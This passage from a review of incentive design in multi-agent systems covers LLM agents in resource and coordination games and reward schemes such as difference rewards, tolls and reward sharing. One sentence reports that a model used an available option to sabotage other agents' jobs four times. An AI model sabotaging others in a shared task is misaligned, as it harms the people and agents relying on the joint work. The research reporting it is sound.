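The group goal seems to have made the group less efficient here. But the measure leaves out donations received and, judging by the paper's explanation, counts donations made as spending. Energy passed from one agent to another would then look like a loss. The total energy of all five agents would be a fairer measure of G.

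Larger models paid more per token in these runs, which put them at a disadvantage. When the researchers charged every model the same price, all five earned more than they spent, but the two largest remained the least efficient. Under the selfish goal, the 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 earned 1.51 per unit spent, while the 4-billion version earned 2.76. The larger version used about twice as much energy per round.

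This waste hurt the larger models themselves, so it is not an example of skilled, selfish agents harming others. The models had an easy way to sabotage jobs, but only one of the five used it, four times in total. All five models were in the same group in every run, so it is unknown how a group of only larger models would have done.

### Sixteen jobs and two servers

Current models can fail as a group even when each has correct information and a clear goal. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) describes an experiment in which 16 agents each had to get one job processed before a deadline. They could use server A, which was out of service at first, or server B, which handled two jobs a round. When A recovered, it could handle six jobs a round, but the official status report still listed it as unavailable.

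The researchers set up the last round so that nine jobs were left. If $m$ agents choose A and $b$ choose B, the number of completed jobs is

$$G = \min(m, 6) + \min(b, 2)$$

Seven agents on A and two on B would complete eight jobs. The agents then received a record showing that A had just processed a job successfully. Four models (GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5) sent almost every job to A, leaving B idle, and completed about six. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite sent too many jobs to B and completed 4.9.

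An agent that joins eight others on A has a 67% chance of success, but it would be certain to succeed on B. Crowding onto A is therefore a mistake even for a selfish agent. At the equilibrium Ezaki and colleagues calculate, each agent chooses A with 81% probability and the group completes 7.3 jobs on average. More skilful selfish agents would therefore have completed more jobs as a group.

The agents did not know that nine jobs were left. When the researchers told Haiku this, it still chose A every time. Sol and Opus crowded onto A with medium reasoning effort, as Luna and Haiku did with little or no reasoning effort.

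As in the minority game, the trouble comes from similar agents reacting to the same signal. Ezaki and colleagues tested this by adding a random number to each prompt without explaining what it was for. In some groups all nine agents saw the same number, and in others they saw different ones:

| Model | No number | Same number | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
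| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |

The last two columns use the same prompts, grouped differently. Sol and Gemini chose A about equally often in both cases, but different numbers led members of a group to choose differently. Sol mostly chose B when its number was 0.7 or higher and never when it was lower. The numbers had little effect on Haiku's and Luna's choices.

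Correct information sometimes lowered G. When server A recovered to a capacity of only three, the success record raised the share of Luna agents choosing A from 36% to 91%, and the number of completed jobs fell from 4.7 to 3.8. When only six jobs were left, or the agents had one more round, crowding onto A did not prevent any job from being completed.

### When better models protect a shared resource

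The best-known result in the other direction comes from GovSim, a simulation that Piatti and co-authors introduced in 2024, in which agents harvest a common resource over many rounds. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues write that smaller models consistently depleted the resource despite good intentions. Willis and colleagues note that Curvo and co-authors have since repeated and extended the study in different languages.

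GovSim and the one-shot public goods game reward different skills. A player in the public goods game always earns more by keeping its points, so better reasoning about its own payoff leads it away from cooperation. In GovSim, an agent that depletes the shared stock also loses its own later harvest, so a model that foresees this has a selfish reason to hold back. Foresight alone still leaves some overharvesting, as the harvesting formula showed, but it can prevent the worst mistakes, which seem to have caused the weaker models to fail.

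### Size, reasoning and prompts

These studies differ in what the agents were after, in what could change during the experiment, and in what the researchers varied while keeping the model the same:

| Study | Stated goal | What could change | Varied within one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piche and colleagues | Own points | Model weights | Own or summed payoff in training |
| Willis and colleagues | Selfish or collective | Users' choice of model and goal | Goal, group size |
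| Li and Shirado | None | Record of the last round | Reasoning |
| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | None | Record of the last five rounds | Reasoning effort |
| Hansen and colleagues | Own or group energy | Record of the last ten rounds | Goal, memory, discussion, token price |
| Ezaki and colleagues | Own job | Reports on the servers | Information in the prompt |

Model size is the hardest of these factors to isolate, because larger models usually also differ from smaller ones in their training. The closest comparison of whole groups is between GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game. GPT-4o groups earned 48.1 tokens a round and GPT-4o-mini groups earned 41.4, although GPT-4o-mini contributed slightly more. GPT-4o almost never punished anyone.

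## Changing the reward so that learning helps the group

Piche and colleagues' language-model agents learned to play greedily when each was rewarded with its own payoff. When the researchers changed only the reward, to the sum of both agents' payoffs, the agents learned to play nearly optimally. Rewarding agents for the total is the simplest remedy, but it becomes harder for them to learn from as the group grows. Other rewards give each agent a clearer signal, but computing them requires more knowledge of the system.

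### Team reward

A team reward is aligned by definition, because every agent's reward is G. *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* reports that the bar's learners reached the best possible G with this reward after 1,250 weeks with one valuable night and 6,500 weeks with seven equal nights. In a typical run with equal nights, G was 6.01 at week 2,000, less than half of the best possible 13.24.

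Noise in G causes the delay. Suppose only one night is valuable and all 168 agents still choose at random. An agent that stays away from that night raises G by 0.40 on average. But the choices of the other 167 agents make G vary from week to week with a standard deviation of about 1.9, almost five times as much. By hand calculation, an agent would need about 90 visits to the valuable night, spread over about 640 weeks, before the harm from its visits stood out from chance by two standard errors.

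Learnability measures this problem. It compares how strongly agent $i$'s reward $g_i$ depends on the agent's own action with how strongly it depends on everyone else's:

$$\lambda_i = \frac{\left\|\nabla_i\, g_i\right\|}{\left\|\nabla_{-i}\, g_i\right\|}$$

Here $\nabla_i$ is the slope with respect to the agent's own action, and $\nabla_{-i}$ is the slope with respect to the actions of all the others. Under a team reward, every additional agent adds to the denominator. Accordingly, the learners in the bar problem did well with a team reward in small groups but did worse as the group grew.

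High learnability helps the group only if the reward is also aligned with the group's goal. The rovers' selfish reward was easy to learn from, but it led them to duplicate one another's work.

A team reward also needs central communication. Somebody has to collect the attendance for all seven nights and send the result to every agent.

### Difference reward

A difference reward keeps the alignment and removes much of the noise. It gives an agent G minus what G would be if the agent had taken some fixed action $c_i$, or no action at all, while all the others did the same as before:

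$$D_i(a_i, a_{-i}) = G(a_i, a_{-i}) - G(c_i, a_{-i})$$

Wolpert and colleagues call this "wonderful life utility" after Frank Capra's film *It's a Wonderful Life*, in which a man sees what the world would be like if he had never been born.

The proof of alignment takes two lines. Compare the agent's rewards for any two actions $a_i$ and $a_i'$:

$$D_i(a_i, a_{-i}) - D_i(a_i', a_{-i}) = \big[G(a_i, a_{-i}) - G(c_i, a_{-i})\big] - \big[G(a_i', a_{-i}) - G(c_i, a_{-i})\big]$$

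$$= G(a_i, a_{-i}) - G(a_i', a_{-i})$$

The subtracted term does not depend on what the agent does, so it cancels when two of the agent's actions are compared. If one action is better than the other for G, it is better for the agent by the same amount.

At the bar, an agent affects only the night it attends, so the other six nights also cancel. With $x$ visitors on its night, the agent receives $V(x) - V(x-1)$. For the valuable night, this gives:

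| Visitors | Equal-share reward | Difference reward | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.04 | 0.84 | 15.21 |
| 6 | 2.58 | 0.24 | 15.45 |
| 7 | 2.18 | −0.19 | 15.26 |
| 24 | 0.13 | −0.41 | 3.08 |

A night with no value gives a difference reward of zero, so the sixth visitor gains 0.24 by coming and the seventh loses 0.19. Under the equal-share reward, both gain more than 2.

The difference reward also corrects the odd behaviour on seven equal nights. When an agent leaves the perfectly even spread, G rises by 0.006. The agent's equal-share reward falls, but its difference reward rises by the same amount as G.

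In the experiment, agents with difference rewards reached the best possible G in both versions of the bar. With equal nights, they did so more than 30 times faster than agents with a team reward, which means they took less than about 220 weeks. With one valuable night, they were five times faster according to one of the two papers on the experiment, and more than four times faster according to the other. Adding more agents had little effect.

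The researchers estimate that the difference reward has about 11 times the learnability of the team reward here. A calculation for the one-night bar with random choices gives a similar figure. In that calculation, a visit to the valuable night earns an average difference reward of −0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.18, about a tenth of the noise in G, so the agent could learn from almost any single visit that it should have stayed away.

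To calculate its difference reward at the bar, an agent needs only the formula for a night's value and the attendance on the night it chose. More generally, difference rewards require someone to work out G for a situation that never happened. In *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues (2014) write that designers can usually estimate this even in very complex settings, such as air traffic over the United States.

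Difference rewards can still be too small to learn from. With all 168 agents on the valuable night, each has a difference reward of about minus one ten-billionth, because one departure hardly changes a total that is already close to zero. This favours leaving, but by too little for a learner to notice. If a designer switched to difference rewards only after selfish learning had filled the bar, the group might not recover. More generally, Devlin and colleagues point out that difference rewards work best when G has a noticeable slope everywhere.

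### Agents that copy a leader

The proof of alignment holds the other agents' actions fixed, but sometimes one agent's choice determines another's. Wolpert and colleagues designed an experiment to explore this weakness. Each leader picks a night, and its two followers always attend the same one. G is the sum of one number per leader. Each number comes from a table with an entry for every combination of nights that the leader and its followers could attend, including combinations that never occur.

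If each agent has its own difference reward, the calculation removes the leader but leaves the followers on the night it chose. An invented example with two nights shows how this goes wrong:

| Leader's night | G | G without the leader | Leader's difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The leader earns more by choosing B, which cuts G from 10 to 2. The subtracted term no longer cancels because it now depends on the leader's choice, through that choice's effect on the followers. If the calculation removes all three agents together, and G is zero without them, the reward becomes 10 for A and 2 for B, so the leader chooses A.

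Wolpert and colleagues built a worst-case table of this kind, in which leaders who maximised their difference rewards would minimise G. When each agent had its own difference reward, G started low and got worse as the agents learned, even though the reward is designed to prevent this. Random groups of three, each with a shared difference reward, did hardly any better.

Regrouping the agents fixed the problem. After 500 weeks, a program measured how often agents had picked the same nights and put those with the most strongly correlated choices into groups of three. G quickly rose to its maximum. In a second set of runs with randomly generated tables, regrouping at week 2,000 briefly lowered G, which then also rose to its maximum.

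The program's task was easy because the followers copied perfectly and the researchers had fixed the group size at the correct number. In a real system, neither condition would be certain. Including too many agents in a group is safer than including too few, because the reward stays aligned as long as the group contains everyone whose actions depend on the agent's choice. However, each unnecessary member adds noise. If one group contains every agent, the reward differs from a team reward only by a constant.

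Tasks with many steps can cause similar problems, because an agent's early actions change the situations the others face later. Devlin and colleagues point out that there must be tasks where difference rewards change the Nash equilibria.

### Bonuses that leave the equilibria unchanged

Potential-based shaping, by contrast, gives agents extra reward for moving to promising states without changing the game's Nash equilibria. It therefore preserves good equilibria but cannot remove bad ones, such as the crowd of 168 on the bar's one valuable night.

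Shaping can help when there are several equilibria. An agent receives the bonus when it enters a promising state and the matching deduction later, so the bonus affects what the agent tries early in training even though it cancels out in the end. If the bonuses guide many agents toward compatible behavior, the agents are more likely to settle into the same good equilibrium.

Devlin and colleagues tested this on a version of the beach problem with 100 agents and five sections. Each section is most valuable with seven visitors, so the best arrangement puts seven agents on each of four sections and the remaining 72 on the fifth. Without shaping, agents did poorly with a selfish local reward, better with a team reward, and best with difference rewards.

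The researchers then combined difference rewards with a potential that encouraged each agent to go to a particular section. These agents settled up to 23.8 times faster than agents with difference rewards alone. But the potential assigned the agents to sections in the best pattern, so the designer had already solved most of the problem. The speed-up shows how quickly agents can use good advice, which a designer who needs learning to find the solution could not give.

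One potential, which attracted agents to slightly overcrowded sections, left them with a lower final G than they reached without it. This is compatible with the theorem, because agents can settle in a worse equilibrium, or in none, even though the equilibria themselves are unchanged. Difference rewards limited the damage, and agents that combined them with the harmful potential reached about the same G as team-reward agents that had the most helpful one.

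A designer with no useful advice to give the agents can use the subtracted term of the difference reward, G without the agent, as the potential. This version beat the plain team reward in all the experiments. It did worse than the hand-written potential on the one-step beach, but better when agents had five steps per episode.

A second task showed that an aligned reward is not always the best one to learn from. Four agents moved around a grid to observe four points of interest, and G counted only the best observation of each point. Agents with a selfish reward did as well as agents with difference rewards on a 10-by-10 grid, and clearly better on a 100-by-100 grid.

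Devlin and colleagues explain that these agents were less likely to get in one another's way and that their selfish rewards had little noise. The difference reward was probably also uninformative much of the time, because it is zero whenever another agent has a better view of the same points, and all four agents started close together. Adding a potential that simply encouraged agents to leave the centre raised the performance of difference rewards by 196% on the large grid, enough to beat every other reward tested.

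### Tolls

A designer may not control the rewards of agents that belong to other people, but can still charge them. Suppose each of the $x$ visitors to a night pays a toll equal to its externality. If $r(x)$ is the equal-share reward, what the visitor keeps is

$$r(x) - (x-1)\big[r(x-1) - r(x)\big] = x\,r(x) - (x-1)\,r(x-1) = V(x) - V(x-1)$$

This is exactly the difference reward. Like the compensation payments described earlier, the toll keeps attendance on the valuable night from rising above six people. Learners respond to the number they receive, regardless of where it comes from, so the good results with difference rewards at the bar are also evidence that exact tolls work.

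A constant entry price can achieve the same attendance. Any price between 2.18 and 2.58 attracts the sixth visitor and deters the seventh. The designer must know the reward at the best attendance but does not need to recalculate the charge each week.

Under the exact toll, six visitors together pay 14.01 out of a G of 15.45 and keep only 1.44. If that money disappears, the group loses most of what the toll saved. If the designer divides it equally among all 168 agents, each gets about 0.08 a week. One agent's choice barely changes this refund, so the incentive to stay away remains.

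*Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* considers what happens when the bar itself sets the price and learns from experience. A customer's reward is the enjoyment $U(K)$ of an evening with $K$ visitors, minus the price $p$. The bar earns $pK$ and pays running costs $C(K)$. Adding everyone's rewards gives

$$K\,\big[U(K) - p\big] + \big[pK - C(K)\big] = K\,U(K) - C(K)$$

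The price cancels out, so it affects total welfare only through attendance. A good price would bring attendance to the level that maximises this total. But the bar maximises its own profit and, according to the paper, may charge too much, keeping away customers who would have added to the total.

This warning does not follow from the formula alone. If all customers are identical and keep coming until the price cancels their enjoyment, they gain nothing overall and the bar's profit equals total welfare. A bar that maximises profit would then choose the attendance that maximises total welfare.

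The conflict appears when customers value the evening differently. Suppose ten people value it at 1, 2 and so on up to 10, and crowding and costs are negligible. Free entry produces a total value of 55. Profit is highest at a price of 5 or 6, and even at 5, four people stay away and the total value is only 45.

When the bar and its customers are both learning, prices and attendance may also keep fluctuating. In the paper's example, a large discount fills the bar, the crowd spoils the evening, customers stay away the following week and the bar offers another discount. The paper contains no simulation and does not prove that prices and attendance would settle.

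### Sharing rewards

Agents can also take account of their effects on others by sharing what they earn. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* studies agents that commit in advance to a fixed split. Each of $n$ agents keeps a fraction $s$ of its own reward $R_i$ and divides the rest equally among the others, so that it ends up with

$$R_i' = s\,R_i + \frac{1-s}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j$$

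At $s = 1$ the agents are selfish, and at $s = 1/n$ each agent receives an equal share of the total (a team reward). The self-interest level is the largest $s$ at which every agent prefers to cooperate. A high level means a little sharing is enough to make them cooperate.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the textbook, an agent facing a cooperator receives −1 for cooperating and $-5(1-s)$ for defecting, so it prefers to cooperate if $s$ is below 0.8. Facing a defector, it receives $-5s$ for cooperating and −3 for defecting, so it prefers to cooperate if $s$ is below 0.6. The self-interest level is therefore 0.6, and agents that give away slightly more than 40% of their rewards have no reason to defect.

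The bar problem needs far more sharing because each of the 168 agents receives only a tiny part of any other agent's reward, so its own reward barely reflects the harm it does to others. By hand calculation, the seventh visitor to the valuable night stays away only if agents keep less than 0.65% of their own rewards, hardly more than the 0.60% they keep under a team reward. In a large group, even giving away 90% of each reward may change almost nothing. If agents in the bar problem keep the other 10%, selfish agents continue to arrive until there are 103 visitors and G is practically zero.

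The paper estimates the level for more complex games by experiment. It first trains selfish agents, then reduces $s$ step by step until the group does about as well as it ever will. This is a demanding test, because the agents start with selfish habits. With seven agents in each game, it found these thresholds:

| Game | Self-interest level | Own reward compared with each other agent's |
|---|---|---|
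| Commons Harvest | 0.29 to 0.33 | Works at 2.5 times the weight, fails at 3 times |
| Clean Up | 0.25 to 0.29 | Works at twice the weight, fails at 2.5 times |

In Commons Harvest, the average total harvest rose abruptly, from 295 when agents kept 33% of their rewards to 540 when they kept 29%. The threshold in Clean Up is less certain. The total there was about 10% lower when agents kept 29% of their rewards than when they kept 25%, and the difference only just passed a lenient statistical test with five training runs.

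Agents needed less sharing if they had not already learned to overharvest. In a separate test, agents that had trained alone were put together. They learned to cooperate even when they kept slightly more than the threshold, though more slowly. Introducing sharing early may therefore require less of it than trying to rescue a group after its harvest has collapsed.

In a third game, Externality Mushrooms, sharing rewards slightly reduced the total reward. Agents can eat mushrooms that reward only the eater or mushrooms that reward everyone, and eating either kind makes more of that kind grow. The paper concludes that even a selfish agent does better in the long run by eating the mushrooms that reward everyone. Agents trained without a gradual increase in group size failed to discover this, so their poor result came from difficulty in learning, not from selfish incentives.

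### When full sharing is too much

Complete sharing often does not work best, even when sharing removes the conflict. In the separate test with agents that had trained alone, totals in both Commons Harvest and Clean Up were highest at the self-interest level rather than with a full team reward. The paper suggests that agents learn more easily when their actions still noticeably affect their own rewards.

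*The Impact of Teams in Multiagent Systems* (Radke, 2023) found a larger effect in a version of Clean Up with six agents. Agents that put a weight of 0.2 on their own rewards and most of the rest on the group's earned 33% more than agents that put weight only on the group's. Four of the slightly selfish agents picked apples, compared with two of the fully cooperative ones. Guo and colleagues' result with partial sharing is consistent with this.

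These results fit the trade-off between alignment and learnability. A little selfishness makes the reward less aligned but also less noisy, and the reduction in noise can matter more than the loss of alignment. The best mixture depends on the game and the size of the group. A mixture that suits six agents in Clean Up would still let performance collapse in the one-night bar.

### Agents that set incentives for one another

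A designer can also let agents adjust the mixture themselves instead of choosing it in advance. In D3C, a method proposed by Gemp and colleagues, each agent decides how much of its reward to keep and how much to pass to each of the others. It starts by keeping 99%. It leaves the split alone while its results improve and tries a different one when they get worse. The agents only redistribute rewards, so the total stays the same.

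D3C brought the average journey time close to the best possible on the four-driver version of Braess's network, where selfish learners ended with 80-minute journeys. In a five-agent version of Clean Up, it raised both the total and the individual rewards above those of selfish learners. Agents trained to maximise the total always split into three that ate apples and two that cleaned and got none, whereas D3C agents took turns.

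The method requires every agent to broadcast its reward to all the others, which takes a lot of communication in a large population. The drivers had exact information about how their choices affected travel times, but agents in a coin-collecting game had to estimate such effects from experience. One pair of these agents learned to cooperate, went back to taking each other's coins for a while, and then cooperated again.

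Other methods let agents reward or penalise their peers directly. Many use fixed incentives, which fail when the scale of the rewards changes. Suppose the four payoffs in a Prisoner's Dilemma are 0 for exploiting a cooperator, −1 for mutual cooperation, −2 for mutual defection and −3 for being exploited. One existing method needs an incentive of at least 1 to make cooperation worthwhile. If all the payoffs are multiplied by ten, the dilemma is the same but the incentive must be at least 10.

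*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by having agents exchange differences between their rewards. An agent that has done at least as well as it expected sends its latest reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour subtracts this reward from its own recent average reward and sends back the difference. With two agents, the sender adds the difference to its reward and the neighbour subtracts it. If only one of them sends a reward, the sender's own reward cancels out and it ends up with the neighbour's average.

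Suppose one agent has been exploiting the other for some time. The exploiter received 0 and its partner averaged −3, so the exchange leaves the exploiter with −3 and the partner with 0. Cooperating is now better for both. If all the payoffs grow tenfold, so do the differences, and the method needs no adjustment.

The deterrent is weaker at first. If both agents have been cooperating and one defects, its partner's average is still close to −1, so the defector ends up with about −1, the same as if it had cooperated. It begins to lose only as its partner's average falls.

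Altmann and colleagues found that their agents kept cooperating in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma whose rewards gradually changed in scale, while two earlier methods got worse. They proved that the exchange makes cooperation the better choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but not that learners will always find it. The method also relies on agents reporting their rewards honestly and accepting the deductions, and an agent's owner could switch the exchange off to gain an advantage.

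### Limits of alignment

Aligned agents can still overshoot by changing together when they learn from difference rewards. With seven agents on the valuable night, the reward gives each of them an incentive to leave, and if they all leave in the same week, G drops from 15.26 to zero. Gradual changes make this less likely, but the reward does not determine which agent should leave.

Aligned agents can also settle on an outcome that no agent can improve alone, although a joint change would improve it. In the two-token game, suppose both agents receive a team reward and agent 1 has not learned to go right. Agent 2 steps left and collects the token worth 10. If it went right instead, it would collect only 5. Agent 1 cannot raise G by going right either, because the larger token is gone by the time it gets there. The best total, 15, requires both agents to go right.

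This trap is easy to escape because agent 1 loses nothing by trying the right-hand squares, and once it does so regularly, agent 2 gains by switching. In general, there may be no first step that loses nothing. Wolpert and colleagues prove only that when every agent with an aligned reward is doing as well as it can given the others, G is at a critical point, where its slope is zero. That point can be a local maximum far below the highest value of G.

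The Commons Harvest experiment ended in a state of this kind, or close to one. When seven agents fully shared their rewards, the group escaped the collapse but still harvested less than a single agent had alone. All seven would have earned more if one had used the policy learned by the single agent while the other six waited in an empty corner.
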